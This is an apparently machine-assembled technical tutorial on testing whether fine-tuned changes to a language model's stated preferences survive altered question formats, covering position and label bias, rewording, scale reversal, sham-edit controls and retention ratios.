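# Testing fine-tuned changes to language model preferences on altered question formats

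## How model preferences are measured and changed by fine-tuning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by calculating a probability for every token that could come next. When people ask a model which of two events it would prefer, its answers form patterns regular enough to study, which researchers call preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use the term to mean only that a model's choices look as if some ordering of the options had generated them, without claiming that the model has an inner life.

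The options are usually outcomes, short descriptions of a state of the world. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 of them, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Developers can use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, to change how the model ranks outcomes. A preference edit is fine-tuning meant to change which outcomes a model favours, or how strongly. The target outcome is the one the developer wants the model to favour more or less.

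### Three ways of asking

Most of this research uses forced choice, in which the model reads two outcomes and must pick one: "Which would you prefer? Option A: you receive a kayak. Option B: you receive a pet parrot. Reply with only A or B." In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, and counted the answers.

If the model's weights are public, nobody needs to sample. One pass through the network gives a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the probabilities follow from the logits by a fixed rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, build their method on that rule. For the two answer letters it reduces to

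$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the logits and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The left-hand side is the log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. An even split gives log-odds of 0, a 75 per cent choice of A gives about 1.1, 90 per cent gives 2.2 and 99 per cent gives 4.6. Buchanan and Foster read the logit gap as a difference in utility, up to a scale factor. That reading is exact only if nothing except the content of the options moves the logits, and their own tests found that other things do.

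A rating-scale question covers one outcome at a time: "From 1 to 10, how good would it be if you received a pet parrot? Reply with a number." The score is either the number in the reply or the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A free-text question doesn't fix the form of the answer: "You could receive either a kayak or a pet parrot. Explain in two sentences which you would take." A person or a second model then has to judge which outcome the reply favours, and either will sometimes get it wrong, especially when the reply hedges.

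### From choices to a utility scale

A pile of pairwise choices is hard to interpret until it becomes a single scale. The usual tool is a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome $o$ as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The model chooses $x$ over $y$ whenever the draw for $x$ comes out higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, and its standard deviation, written $s$ here, is the square root of the two variances added together. The probability that the model picks $x$ is therefore

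$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, the kayak a mean of 0, and both a variance of 0.5. Then $d$ and $s$ are both 1, and the model picks the parrot 84 per cent of the time. Raise both variances to 2 and the figure falls to 69 per cent, although the means have not moved.

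To fit the model, a program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, but not every pair has to be compared. Mazeika and colleagues picked new pairs as they went, concentrating on outcomes with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a simpler version, with 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and the same variance for every concept. The closely related Bradley-Terry model, described in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, so the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two options' scores.

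These utility scales have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. Anyone comparing utilities from before and after an edit, or from two kinds of question, therefore has to put them on a common scale first.

A common way to test whether one scale fits a model's choices is to predict choices not used in the fitting. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted scales passed a threshold of 85 per cent accuracy on this test. Chawla and colleagues applied a harder test to seven open-weight models. If every option carries the same kind of noise, and $x$ beats $y$ at least half the time and $y$ beats $z$ at least half the time, then $x$ should beat $z$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Nearly all their combinations of model and task broke this rule by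 more than chance allows, even within a fixed wording and order. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome can also break the rule, so this test alone does not rule out the version that Mazeika and colleagues used. However, no set of means can produce an outright cycle. When asked whom to sacrifice in a road accident, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

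Mazeika and colleagues report that the rate of such cycles is below 1 per cent in their largest models. A utility scale therefore seems to be a fair summary of a large model's preferences, but for some smaller models it may average over several conflicting orderings.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning starts from answers that the developer supplies. The training procedure compares the model's probabilities with those answers and adjusts the weights a little to bring the two closer, many times over. When the answers are single letters, the quantity to minimise for one question is

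$$-p \ln P(A) - (1-p)\ln P(B)$$

where $p$ is the share of A answers that the developer wants. Mazeika and colleagues used this loss to pull a model's choices towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Kayaks and parrots appear nowhere in it. They enter only through the prompt, and any change to the weights that puts the right letter after the right prompt lowers the loss equally well.

Preference optimisation starts from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from such comparisons to score answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. For one-letter answers, this measure is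 exactly the change in the log-odds of the two letters, so DPO changes the same quantity as supervised fine-tuning. The reward models used in RLHF favour some answers because of their position in a list. *One Bias After Another* (2026) documents this bias in strong reward models and warns that RLHF can pass it on to the language model.

Buchanan and Foster's study contains a clear preference edit. They described investment portfolios by expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, and defined utility as

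$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, started with an estimated $\beta$ of about 0.009. One edit aimed at 0.0001, which is close to indifference towards risk, and another at 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios the authors worked out the utility difference under the target, multiplied it by a scale factor, and trained the model to give the two letters log-odds of that size.

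Suppose portfolio A returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and portfolio B returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 40. With a scale factor of 1, the first target gives log-odds of about −4.8 for choosing A, so a model that meets it almost never picks A. The second target gives about +2.1, so the model picks A nearly nine times in ten. On pairs of portfolios that were not in the training data, the estimates for the edited models were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close to target. The authors say each target falls within the 95 per cent interval, but the standard errors in the paper put it just outside.

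### Format artifacts

A model's valuation is the part of its answers that depends on the outcomes, regardless of how the question is asked. A format artifact is a pattern in the answers caused by the form of the question. Five kinds of artifact matter most for preference edits.

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to multiple-choice knowledge questions in each of the four positions. Accuracy varied by up to 57 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and, depending on the prompt, by 2 to 8 points for GPT-5.2. Those questions have right answers, and the options are rarely close for a strong model, but options are often more evenly matched when the question asks for a preference. Buchanan and Foster swapped the two portfolios and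 counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same slot both times. The models never did so when one portfolio was plainly better, but they did in 14 per cent of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42 per cent of pairs with equal utility.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in almost all the models that Li and colleagues tested on English questions, but the estimated bias grew in the four models that Buchanan and Foster asked to reason first. Robustness on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of robustness on questions about preferences.

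Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias more benignly, concluding that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the offer was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the same-letter answers into an even split.

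Label bias is a preference for the symbol itself, such as the letter A, which may simply be a more common token than D. In an ordinary list, it can't be separated from position bias because each letter has a fixed place. *PageRecall* (2026) reports a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, but D was always the last option, so the counts could not show whether the letter or its position was responsible. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its own test, in which letter and position always changed together.

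Wording effects are shifts in measured preferences caused by paraphrasing the question. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact table, the estimated $\beta$ of the unedited Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. This changed $\beta$ more than their edit to 0.0045 did, without any training. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between GPT-4o's utilities under different phrasings and labels, which suggests that its ranking of outcomes largely carries over. But a correlation stays the same if every utility halves, so these results don't establish whether the strength of a preference also carries over.

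Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to endorse whatever statement a question contains, and it is well documented in human surveys. Language models may have the opposite tendency. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) turned neutral two-option questions about English legal texts into yes/no questions, and all five models gave more answers equivalent to "no". For four of the five, "no" also became more common when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where it means agreement, so their bias was towards the word rather than towards disagreeing. On rating scales, models can similarly favour particular numbers, as when a model gives almost everything a 7.

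### One score, two explanations

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to favour a pet parrot. The model picks the parrot over a kayak 30 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards. The log-odds of picking the parrot have risen by 2.2, and a refitted Thurstonian model will show a higher mean utility for the parrot.

A model that chooses the parrot after fine-tuning may value the parrot more, or it may only have learned a habit of answering. If the parrot was always the first option in training, the model may have learned to answer "A", which swapping the order of the options would reveal. Swapping would not reveal a subtler habit of giving the parrot's letter whenever a prompt has two lettered options and asks for a single letter. This habit produces the same score as a real change in valuation on every pair and in both orders, but it may have no effect on ratings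 or written answers.

A fine-tuned model can also score well despite an obvious artifact. An earlier version of Buchanan and Foster's near-neutral edit hit its target $\beta$ almost exactly, but when both options were the same portfolio, the model still split its probability between the option letters about 70 to 30 on average. The score didn't reflect this because its calculation cancels position effects. A later version used a different scale factor and added loss terms to discourage favouring the first label and similar shortcuts, which brought the split close to even.

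The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold out some questions from training and test the model on those, as Buchanan and Foster did with their portfolios. This guards against memorised answers but not against the lettered-option habit, because the held-out questions have the same labels, order, wording, scale and type of answer as the training questions. Detecting that habit also requires testing the model on formats that were not used in training.

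| | Trained format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | Shows whether training took hold | Shows whether the effect depends on the format |
| New items | Shows whether the effect reaches new questions | Mixes both; a drop could come from either |

The upper right cell requires altered versions of training items, each with the same outcomes but one feature of the format changed. Training items are used because the model has already been fine-tuned on their outcomes, so unfamiliar outcomes cannot explain a weaker effect.

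## Building the five altered versions of the training items

To test the parrot edit, a developer needs each training item in several forms. One example item is a forced choice between a kayak and a parrot, and another is a 1-to-6 rating of the parrot alone. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trained its edits entirely on 1-to-6 ratings of short statements. The trained format is the combination of labels, order, wording, scale and answer type in the training items. Here are both example items in that format and in each altered version.

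| Version | Forced-choice item | Rating item |
|---|---|---|
| Trained format | Which would you prefer? Option A: you receive a kayak. Option B: you receive a pet parrot. Reply with only A or B. | How far do you agree? "It would be good to receive a pet parrot." 1 = strongly disagree, 6 = strongly agree. Reply with one number. |
| Relabelled: letters swapped | Which would you prefer? Option B: you receive a kayak. Option A: you receive a pet parrot. Reply with only A or B. | None (swapping the numbers reverses the scale) |
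| Relabelled: new symbols | Which would you prefer? Option K: you receive a kayak. Option R: you receive a pet parrot. Reply with only K or R. | How far do you agree? "It would be good to receive a pet parrot." Reply with one letter from P (strongly disagree) to U (strongly agree). |
| Reordered | Which would you prefer? Option B: you receive a pet parrot. Option A: you receive a kayak. Reply with only A or B. | How far do you agree? "It would be good to receive a pet parrot." 6 = strongly agree, 1 = strongly disagree. Reply with one number. |
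| Reworded: question | Which of these would you rather have happen? Option A: you receive a kayak. Option B: you receive a pet parrot. Reply with only A or B. | What is your level of agreement with this claim? "It would be good to receive a pet parrot." 1 = strongly disagree, 6 = strongly agree. Reply with one number. |
| Reworded: outcomes | Which would you prefer? Option A: someone gives you a kayak to keep. Option B: someone gives you a parrot to keep. Reply with only A or B. | How far do you agree? "It would be good if someone gave you a parrot to keep." 1 = strongly disagree, 6 = strongly agree. Reply with one number. |
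| Reversed: numbers | None | How far do you agree? "It would be good to receive a pet parrot." 1 = strongly agree, 6 = strongly disagree. Reply with one number. |
| Reversed: negation | Which would you rather not receive? Option A: a kayak. Option B: a pet parrot. Reply with only A or B. | How far do you agree? "It would not be good to receive a pet parrot." 1 = strongly disagree, 6 = strongly agree. Reply with one number. |
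| Open response | You could receive either a kayak or a pet parrot. Explain in two sentences which you would take. | What would you think of receiving a pet parrot? Answer in two sentences. |

### Relabelling

In the forced-choice training item, the parrot is option B, so swapping the letters exposes a model that has only learned to answer B. A model that has learned to give the parrot's letter will still choose the parrot after the swap, but it may fail when the letters change to K and R if what it learned depends on seeing A and B. Neither change detects a model that copies whatever label is next to the parrot.

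New symbols introduce their own bias. K may be a more likely token than R, so the developer should run both assignments, with the parrot as R and then as K. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a careful version of this for pairs of survey questions. The experimenters used neutral labels and tested two mappings from label to answer, each with the questions in both orders, and kept each mapping's results separate. They also repeated the meaning of the labels in every message so the model never had to infer it. Chawla and colleagues instead assigned labels at random, which evens out label bias over many questions but doesn't show how large it is for any one question.

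The rating item uses the letters P to U instead of numbers, so the model can't choose a rating because it favours a particular number. But the lettered scale is unfamiliar, and a model that handles it badly will show a smaller effect regardless of what it has learned about parrots.

### Reordering

The obvious way to reverse the list is to write "Option A: you receive a pet parrot. Option B: you receive a kayak." But this changes the parrot's place and its letter together. Separating them takes a two-by-two design:

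| | Parrot is A | Parrot is B |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot first | A: parrot, B: kayak | B: parrot, A: kayak |
| Parrot second | B: kayak, A: parrot | A: kayak, B: parrot (trained format) |

Moving up from the trained format changes only the parrot's place, and moving left changes only its letter.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used this design for pairs of texts labelled 1 and 2, and they give the figures for one pair. Call the texts X and Y. The probability that the model chose X was:

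| | X is 1 | X is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.996 | 0.301 |
| X second | 0.651 | 0.803 |

The average of the four, 0.688, is their corrected score. The label affected the score more than the place did. X averaged 0.82 as number 1 and 0.55 as number 2, compared with 0.65 in first place and 0.73 in second. The widest gap was between lists numbered 1, 2 (average 0.90) and lists numbered 2, 1 (0.48). One pair proves little, but it suggests how the swapped-letter version can fail. If out-of-order labels confuse the model, its answers drift towards an even split, which looks the same as a lost preference. K and R avoid this problem because neither marks a place in a list.

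These prompts are also easy to score wrongly. The formula in Licht and colleagues' appendix assigns label 1 to the wrong text whenever the order is reversed. Applied to their example, it would give 0.46 and reverse the model's choice, whereas their reported 0.688 fits the prompts they describe. It is safer to record which outcome each label stands for in every prompt and to score from that record.

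Asking each item once, with its options in random order, would save money, but it only balances order bias across many examples and doesn't remove it from any single score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that was trained to judge pairs of replies and had learned to favour the first one. Scoring each pair in both orders split the score into a part that depended on content and a part that depended on order. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large.

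The developer also cannot borrow a correction from another set of questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of items for replications of political science studies. It leaned slightly towards the second item in one study and hardly at all in another, although reversing the order flipped about the same share of answers in both (8.8 and 8.5 per cent). Repeating 493 requests word for word gave the same winner 98.6 per cent of the time, so random variation explains only a small part of the flips. Such a repeat takes little compute and is worth adding to any test that samples its answers.

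For the rating item, reordering means listing the scale from 6 down to 1 while each number keeps its meaning. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models used as judges favour scores listed in certain positions, whether the scale has 2, 3, 5 or 9 points. Balancing the positions exactly takes twice as many orderings as the scale has points, which would be 12 here. But for the models that benefited from balancing, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

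A habit triggered by the word "parrot" passes all of these tests, because the word is still there wherever the parrot stands.

### Rewording

The question and the outcome descriptions need to be reworded separately because a drop in the fine-tuning effect means something different in each case. If the effect disappears when "Which would you prefer?" becomes "Which of these would you rather have happen?", the model's new answers depend on how the question is phrased. If it disappears when "you receive a pet parrot" becomes "someone gives you a parrot to keep", the answers depend on the exact wording of the description rather than the event it describes.

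The main danger in rewording a multiple-choice question is that the original options may no longer answer it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, a study of how the mix of opinions in training data shapes a model's answers. They needed 25 variants of each question they took from American opinion surveys, and the procedure they adapted gives the paraphrasing model only the question's stem. Some survey stems are unfinished sentences that the answer options complete. Given one such stem alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced five rewrites that changed the question's meaning, and the original options could not answer any of them. When the prompt also listed the options, with an instruction to leave them unchanged, all five rewrites kept the intended question.

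The paraphrases then went through two filters, both using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The first filter converted each paraphrase and its original question into vectors and kept paraphrases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.) A similar question may still not fit the answer options, so in the second filter Qwen3-8B read each remaining paraphrase with the original options and answered yes or no to whether they made sense together. Up to five paraphrases per question were kept. Four questions had fewer than five, and the missing ones were written by hand.

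Liu and colleagues made up to 20 further variants of each question by swapping in synonyms, and the only filter they describe is the similarity threshold. Some variants are strangely worded, such as "elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views". Odd wording matters less in their study because they used the variants for training and tested on the original questions. In an altered version used for testing, it could lower the effect by itself.

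A rewrite can pass both filters and still change the meaning of the question. "Which would you prefer?" and "Which would you prefer to avoid?" share most of their words, and "a kayak" or "a parrot" would be a sensible answer to either. A person therefore has to read at least a sample of the rewrites.

Reading the altered items won't catch every problem. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to lengthen the options in exam questions without adding hints, checked 100 of the results by hand, and found only one whose meaning had changed. But lengthening just the correct option raised the score of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, from 60 to 89 per cent, and lengthening one wrong option lowered it to 36. GPT-4o's score changed much less, from 85 to 90 in the first case and to 83 in the second. A model may therefore choose a parrot described in twelve words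 over a kayak described in four more often just because the parrot's description is longer, so the developer should keep the difference in length between the two descriptions about the same as it was in training.

Rewriting a statement can also shift its emphasis. Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o reframe their training statements while keeping the same value, scope and direction. For example, it replaced the statement that setting one's own goals in education motivates one to excel with the statement that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated. For all three values reframed from action to restraint or maintenance, the resulting edit had less effect on moral judgements in all three models. Such a rewrite changes too much for this test, even though a quick reader might accept it as a paraphrase.

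### Reversing the scale

An edit that raises the parrot's rating may have taught the model to reply 6 whenever a parrot comes up, or to agree with any statement about parrots. If the numbers are reversed so that 1 means "strongly agree", a model that learned to reply 6 will strongly disagree, while a model that learned to agree will reply 1 and pass. The negated statement detects the habit of agreeing, because the model will also agree that it would *not* be good to receive a parrot. Neither version rules out a habit of praising parrots whenever somebody asks for a rating.

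With reversed numbers, the developer subtracts the reply from 7 to restore the original scale, so a 2 becomes a 5. This subtraction is less exact for the negated statement. Some readers take "not good" to mean "bad", and a model indifferent to parrots could reasonably disagree both that one would be bad and that one would be good. Negation also adds "not" to the prompt, and Braun's finding that models lean towards "no" is a reason to expect side effects.

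Reversing the numbers always changes something else too. "1 = strongly agree, 6 = strongly disagree" lists agreement first, whereas the trained format listed disagreement first. "6 = strongly disagree, 1 = strongly agree" keeps disagreement first, but the numbers run downwards. The developer should run both versions and average the results.

Models' tendency to choose certain numbers complicates the scoring. Licht and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, asked to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. On a 1-to-6 scale, a model that tends to answer 5 scores 5 in the trained format and 2 after recoding, even if its preference hasn't changed. Comparing the edited model with a control that has the same tendency removes most of this effect, provided that the edit hasn't altered the tendency.

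The forced-choice counterpart asks which outcome the model would rather not receive, so the score must count against the outcome it picks. Chawla and colleagues dealt with the same reversal in their road-accident question, where the model picked the person to sacrifice and a high score meant less protection. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put 15 outcomes to eight models in five prompt formats and aligned the scores so that higher always meant more willing to accept the outcome. Before collecting data, he set a rule that a negative correlation between two formats could be a coding error or a real disagreement, and that nobody should report one as the other.

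### Open responses

The free-text version removes letters, numbers and lists together, so it catches a habit tied to lettered options that can go unnoticed in all the other versions. Removing them all at once also makes it hard to trace a drop in the effect to one cause. An intermediate version can help by asking only for a name, as in "Which would you prefer, a kayak or a pet parrot? Reply with the name only." If the effect persists in that version but disappears when the model answers in full sentences, the missing labels aren't the cause. The cause may be the explanation, since a model that writes out reasons before choosing may choose differently. The prompt should therefore specify whether the choice or the explanation comes first.

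Coders then have to turn the replies into data. For the forced-choice item, five codes are enough: parrot, kayak, no clear choice, refusal, and unusable. A bare "B" is unusable but worth counting separately, because it shows the trained answer type carrying over to a question without lettered options. For the rating item, coders can place each reply on the original six-point scale. The coding rules and some worked examples should be written down before anyone reads the test replies.

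Coding should also be blind. Someone other than the coders removes the model names and shuffles all the models' replies together, and the coders aren't told which outcome the edit targeted. Licht and colleagues took this precaution when they compared two ways of scoring texts. Their four annotators judged 60 pairs in random order without knowing which method had ranked which text higher. The precaution mattered because two of the four were members of the research team.

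Two coders should work independently, and how closely they agree limits how small an effect they can detect. When two annotators rated value labels for Nie and colleagues on five-point scales, their ratings matched in 58 per cent of cases on one question and 72 per cent on another, and were within one point more than 90 per cent of the time. Disagreement of that size could easily hide a half-point change in the parrot's rating. A language model can do the coding more cheaply, but it may favour the first category in the list, so the order of the categories should vary and a person should check a sample.

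Refusals are a problem because they are rarely spread evenly across question formats and models. In Hung's study, the format that asked for an exchange rate between outcomes gave usable answers 71.9 per cent of the time, while one that graded intensity in words gave them 92.3 per cent of the time. Most of the unusable answers came from three of the eight models, which Hung had to leave out of the main analysis.

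Chawla and colleagues noticed that models which refuse to choose may say that they are picking at random, and they built this into their statistical model. If a model picks at random with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise picks the parrot with probability $p$, the observed share of parrots is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

With $p$ at 0.8 and $\alpha$ at 0.3, the share is 0.71 and the log-odds fall from 1.4 to 0.9. A version that draws more refusals will therefore show a smaller effect even if the model favours the parrot just as much. Leaving refusals out avoids this but keeps only the questions the model answered, which may differ between models. The developer should report refusals for each model and version, and calculate the effect both without refusals and with them counted as even splits. If the two results point to different conclusions, the evidence from that version is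 inconclusive.

### Three models and a comprehension check

The developer gives every version to the edited model, the original model and a sham edit. The sham edit is a control fine-tuned in the same way on the same prompts, but with the original model's answers unchanged. For example, Nie and colleagues wrote 594 statements expressing ten values, such as achievement and security, and combined them with paraphrased templates into 16,000 rating questions. To weaken achievement, they set the answer to every achievement statement to 1 and kept the others at the rating the original model gave most often. They trained their control on the same questions with no ratings changed.

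Any difference between the edited model and the sham-edited model should then come from the changed answers. The difference between the sham-edited model and the original shows the effect of training on the format alone. Training on thousands of one-digit answers might make the model refuse less often or strengthen its preference for a number it already favours, and a developer who compared the edited model only with the original would mistake these changes for effects of the edit.

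Training the sham edit only on the original model's most common answer can make the real edit look bigger than it is. If the original model picks the kayak 70 per cent of the time and the parrot 30 per cent, this training pushes the 30 per cent towards zero. For forced choices, the developer can avoid this by training the sham edit on the original model's probabilities. In the loss function given earlier, $p$ becomes the share of A answers that the original model gave, here 0.7.

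None of this helps if a model can't use the format. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case in their base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Before any fine-tuning, these models chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set, so Liu and colleagues did not treat the answers as preferences. Milder failures are harder to spot. For example, GPT-4o's score fell by 25 points when Zhao and colleagues turned multiple-choice exam questions into pairs of true-or-false judgements.

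Each version therefore needs some items that are unrelated to parrots and have an obvious answer. A forced-choice item could pair "you receive $1,000" with "you lose $1,000", or ask which of two American cities has more people, as Chawla and colleagues did. For ratings, "Paris is the capital of France" should get a 6 in the trained format and a 1 with the numbers reversed. "Paris is not the capital of France" should get a 1 in the trained format.

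All three models have to pass the obvious items in every version, at a threshold that the developer sets beforehand. One general screening is not enough. All eight of Hung's models passed a 50-question test for refusals before the study, including the three that later gave too few usable scores. If the original model passes with reversed numbers and both fine-tuned models fail, the training has probably taught them to ignore the key to the scale. The developer should report this format artifact, but the parrot's rating in that version is uninterpretable and should not be counted as a lost preference. If all three pass and the edited model's rating of the parrot still falls back, a misread scale is unlikely to be the explanation. It remains possible because the obvious items test only the ends of the scale, and most ratings of parrots will fall somewhere in the middle.

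## Calculating how much of the effect remains

After both fine-tuned models have answered every version, the developer has two scores per version, one for the edited model and one for the sham edit. The edit effect is the difference between them:

$$E_f = S_f^{\text{edited}} - S_f^{\text{sham}}$$

Here $f$ is the version and $S$ is the log-odds of choosing the target outcome, averaged over the items. For rating items, $S$ is the average rating. The retention ratio is the edit effect on an altered version divided by the edit effect in the trained format:

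$$R_f = \frac{E_f}{E_{\text{trained}}}$$

If the parrot edit raises the log-odds by 2.0 in the trained format and by 1.5 with a reworded question, the retention ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. A ratio of zero means the edit has no effect with the reworded question, and a negative ratio means it shifts the log-odds in the opposite direction.

Subtracting the sham edit's score removes any bias the two models share, such as an equal lean towards the letter K. The remainder could be a new valuation, a format artifact or both, and a single ratio can't separate them.

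### Splitting the effect by order

Suppose every training item put the parrot first, as option A. The altered version swaps the outcomes, so the parrot comes second and becomes option B. Let $v$ be the part of the log-odds that follows the parrot to either position, and $a$ the part that belongs to the first slot and its letter. The log-odds of choosing the parrot are then

$$L_{\text{first}} = v + a, \qquad L_{\text{second}} = v - a$$

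Adding the two equations cancels $a$, and subtracting them cancels $v$:

$$v = \frac{L_{\text{first}} + L_{\text{second}}}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{second}}}{2}$$

Buchanan and Foster apply an equivalent correction to their portfolio questions. They always take the log-odds of A over B, regardless of which portfolio is A, so for them half the difference gives the preference and half the sum gives the position bias. Code that mixes the two conventions will report the bias as the preference.

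Here are some made-up results for the parrot:

| | Parrot first (trained format) | Parrot second | $v$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Edited model | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Edit effect | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The retention ratio is 0.8 / 2.0, or 40 per cent. Valuation accounts for 1.4 of the 2.0 gained, or 70 per cent, and a learned preference for the first slot accounts for the other 0.6. Swapping the outcomes moves the parrot to the second slot, so the slot preference subtracts 0.6 instead of adding it, which leaves 0.8. The ratio therefore can't be read as showing that 60 per cent of the effect was an artifact.

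In general, the trained effect is the change in $v$ plus the change in $a$, and the reversed effect is the change in $v$ minus the change in $a$. The share of the trained effect that comes from valuation is therefore

$$\frac{1 + R}{2}$$

By this formula, a retention ratio of zero means that half of the effect comes from valuation, and only a ratio of −1 means that none of it does. The formula applies to versions of the question that reverse the artifact. If a version removes the artifact instead, as new symbols remove a habit of answering "A", the retention ratio equals the share of the effect that comes from valuation.

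The change in valuation is at most 1.4, because $v$ also includes any habit of answering with the parrot's letter whenever there are two lettered options. Such a habit would favour the parrot in either position, so only the versions without those letters can remove its contribution.

### Why log-odds and not probabilities

Calculating retention from probabilities gives a different result for the same data. With the parrot first, the sham-edited model picks it 60 per cent of the time and the edited model 92 per cent, a gain of 32 points. With the parrot second, the rates are 40 and 60 per cent, a gain of 20 points, so retention is about 62 per cent. Both calculations are correct. They differ because probabilities are compressed near 100 per cent, so a given change in log-odds adds fewer points when the parrot is first, as in training, and starts with an advantage.

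Averaging probabilities over the two orders is also a problem because it compresses the log-odds. The edited model's average is 76 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.14 rather than the derived 1.4. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes this compression in experiments where models chose between two texts. The share of pairs that a model decided by order ranged from 8 to 84 per cent, and pooling the orders moved the choice rates towards an even split.

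*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for longer lists. If each option's logit is the sum of a content term and a position term, averaging the log-probabilities over a set of orders that puts every option in every position once removes the position term exactly, whereas averaging the probabilities does not.

### When content and position don't simply add

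Zhang and colleagues also show how far real models are from that assumption. On two classification tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed the answer for about 33 per cent of items. If the assumption held, reversal would have changed nothing after averaging over 20 rotations of the list, but it still changed 13.8 per cent of answers on one task and 18.3 per cent on the other. On a task with two options, averaging reduced the changes to zero, but this is not evidence that content and position add, because two options have only two orders and the average includes both, whichever comes first.

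The parrot test has the same limitation. Any two numbers can be split into a $v$ and an $a$, so testing a single pair in two orders can't reveal that the split is wrong. Suppose training taught the model to choose the parrot when it comes first, and nothing else. The effect is 2.0 in the trained order and 0 in the other, which gives 1.0 for both $v$ and $a$. A model that values the parrot more and has also learned to favour the first slot in general could produce the same two figures.

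The developer can distinguish these models by testing pairs without a parrot. If the edited model has learned to favour the first slot in general, it will also favour a kayak listed before a bicycle, by about 1.0 more than the sham-edited model does. If the first-slot preference depends on the parrot, the edit will not increase the preference for the kayak. In that case, the developer should drop the split and report the two effects as they are.

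Position bias can also vary between pairs. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Qwen3-8B favoured the first option by about 0.3 on one set of portfolio pairs and the second option by about 1.0 on randomly drawn pairs. This variation doesn't distort the results as long as the model answers every item in both orders, because each item's bias cancels out.

### What a pure artifact would look like

Each artifact has its own pattern of ratios across the versions, so the versions are most informative together. The table shows the predictions for an edit that always put the parrot first, as option A, if training taught the model only one thing.

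| What training taught | Place changed, letter kept | Letter changed, place kept | Both changed | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To favour the first option | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| To favour the letter A | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| To give the parrot's letter, if the letters are A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To value the parrot more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If $v$ does not change, the edit effect equals the change in $a$ in the trained format and the negative of that change after the swap, which gives the −1s. New symbols give 0 when the habit concerns the letter A, because nothing in the prompt triggers it any more.

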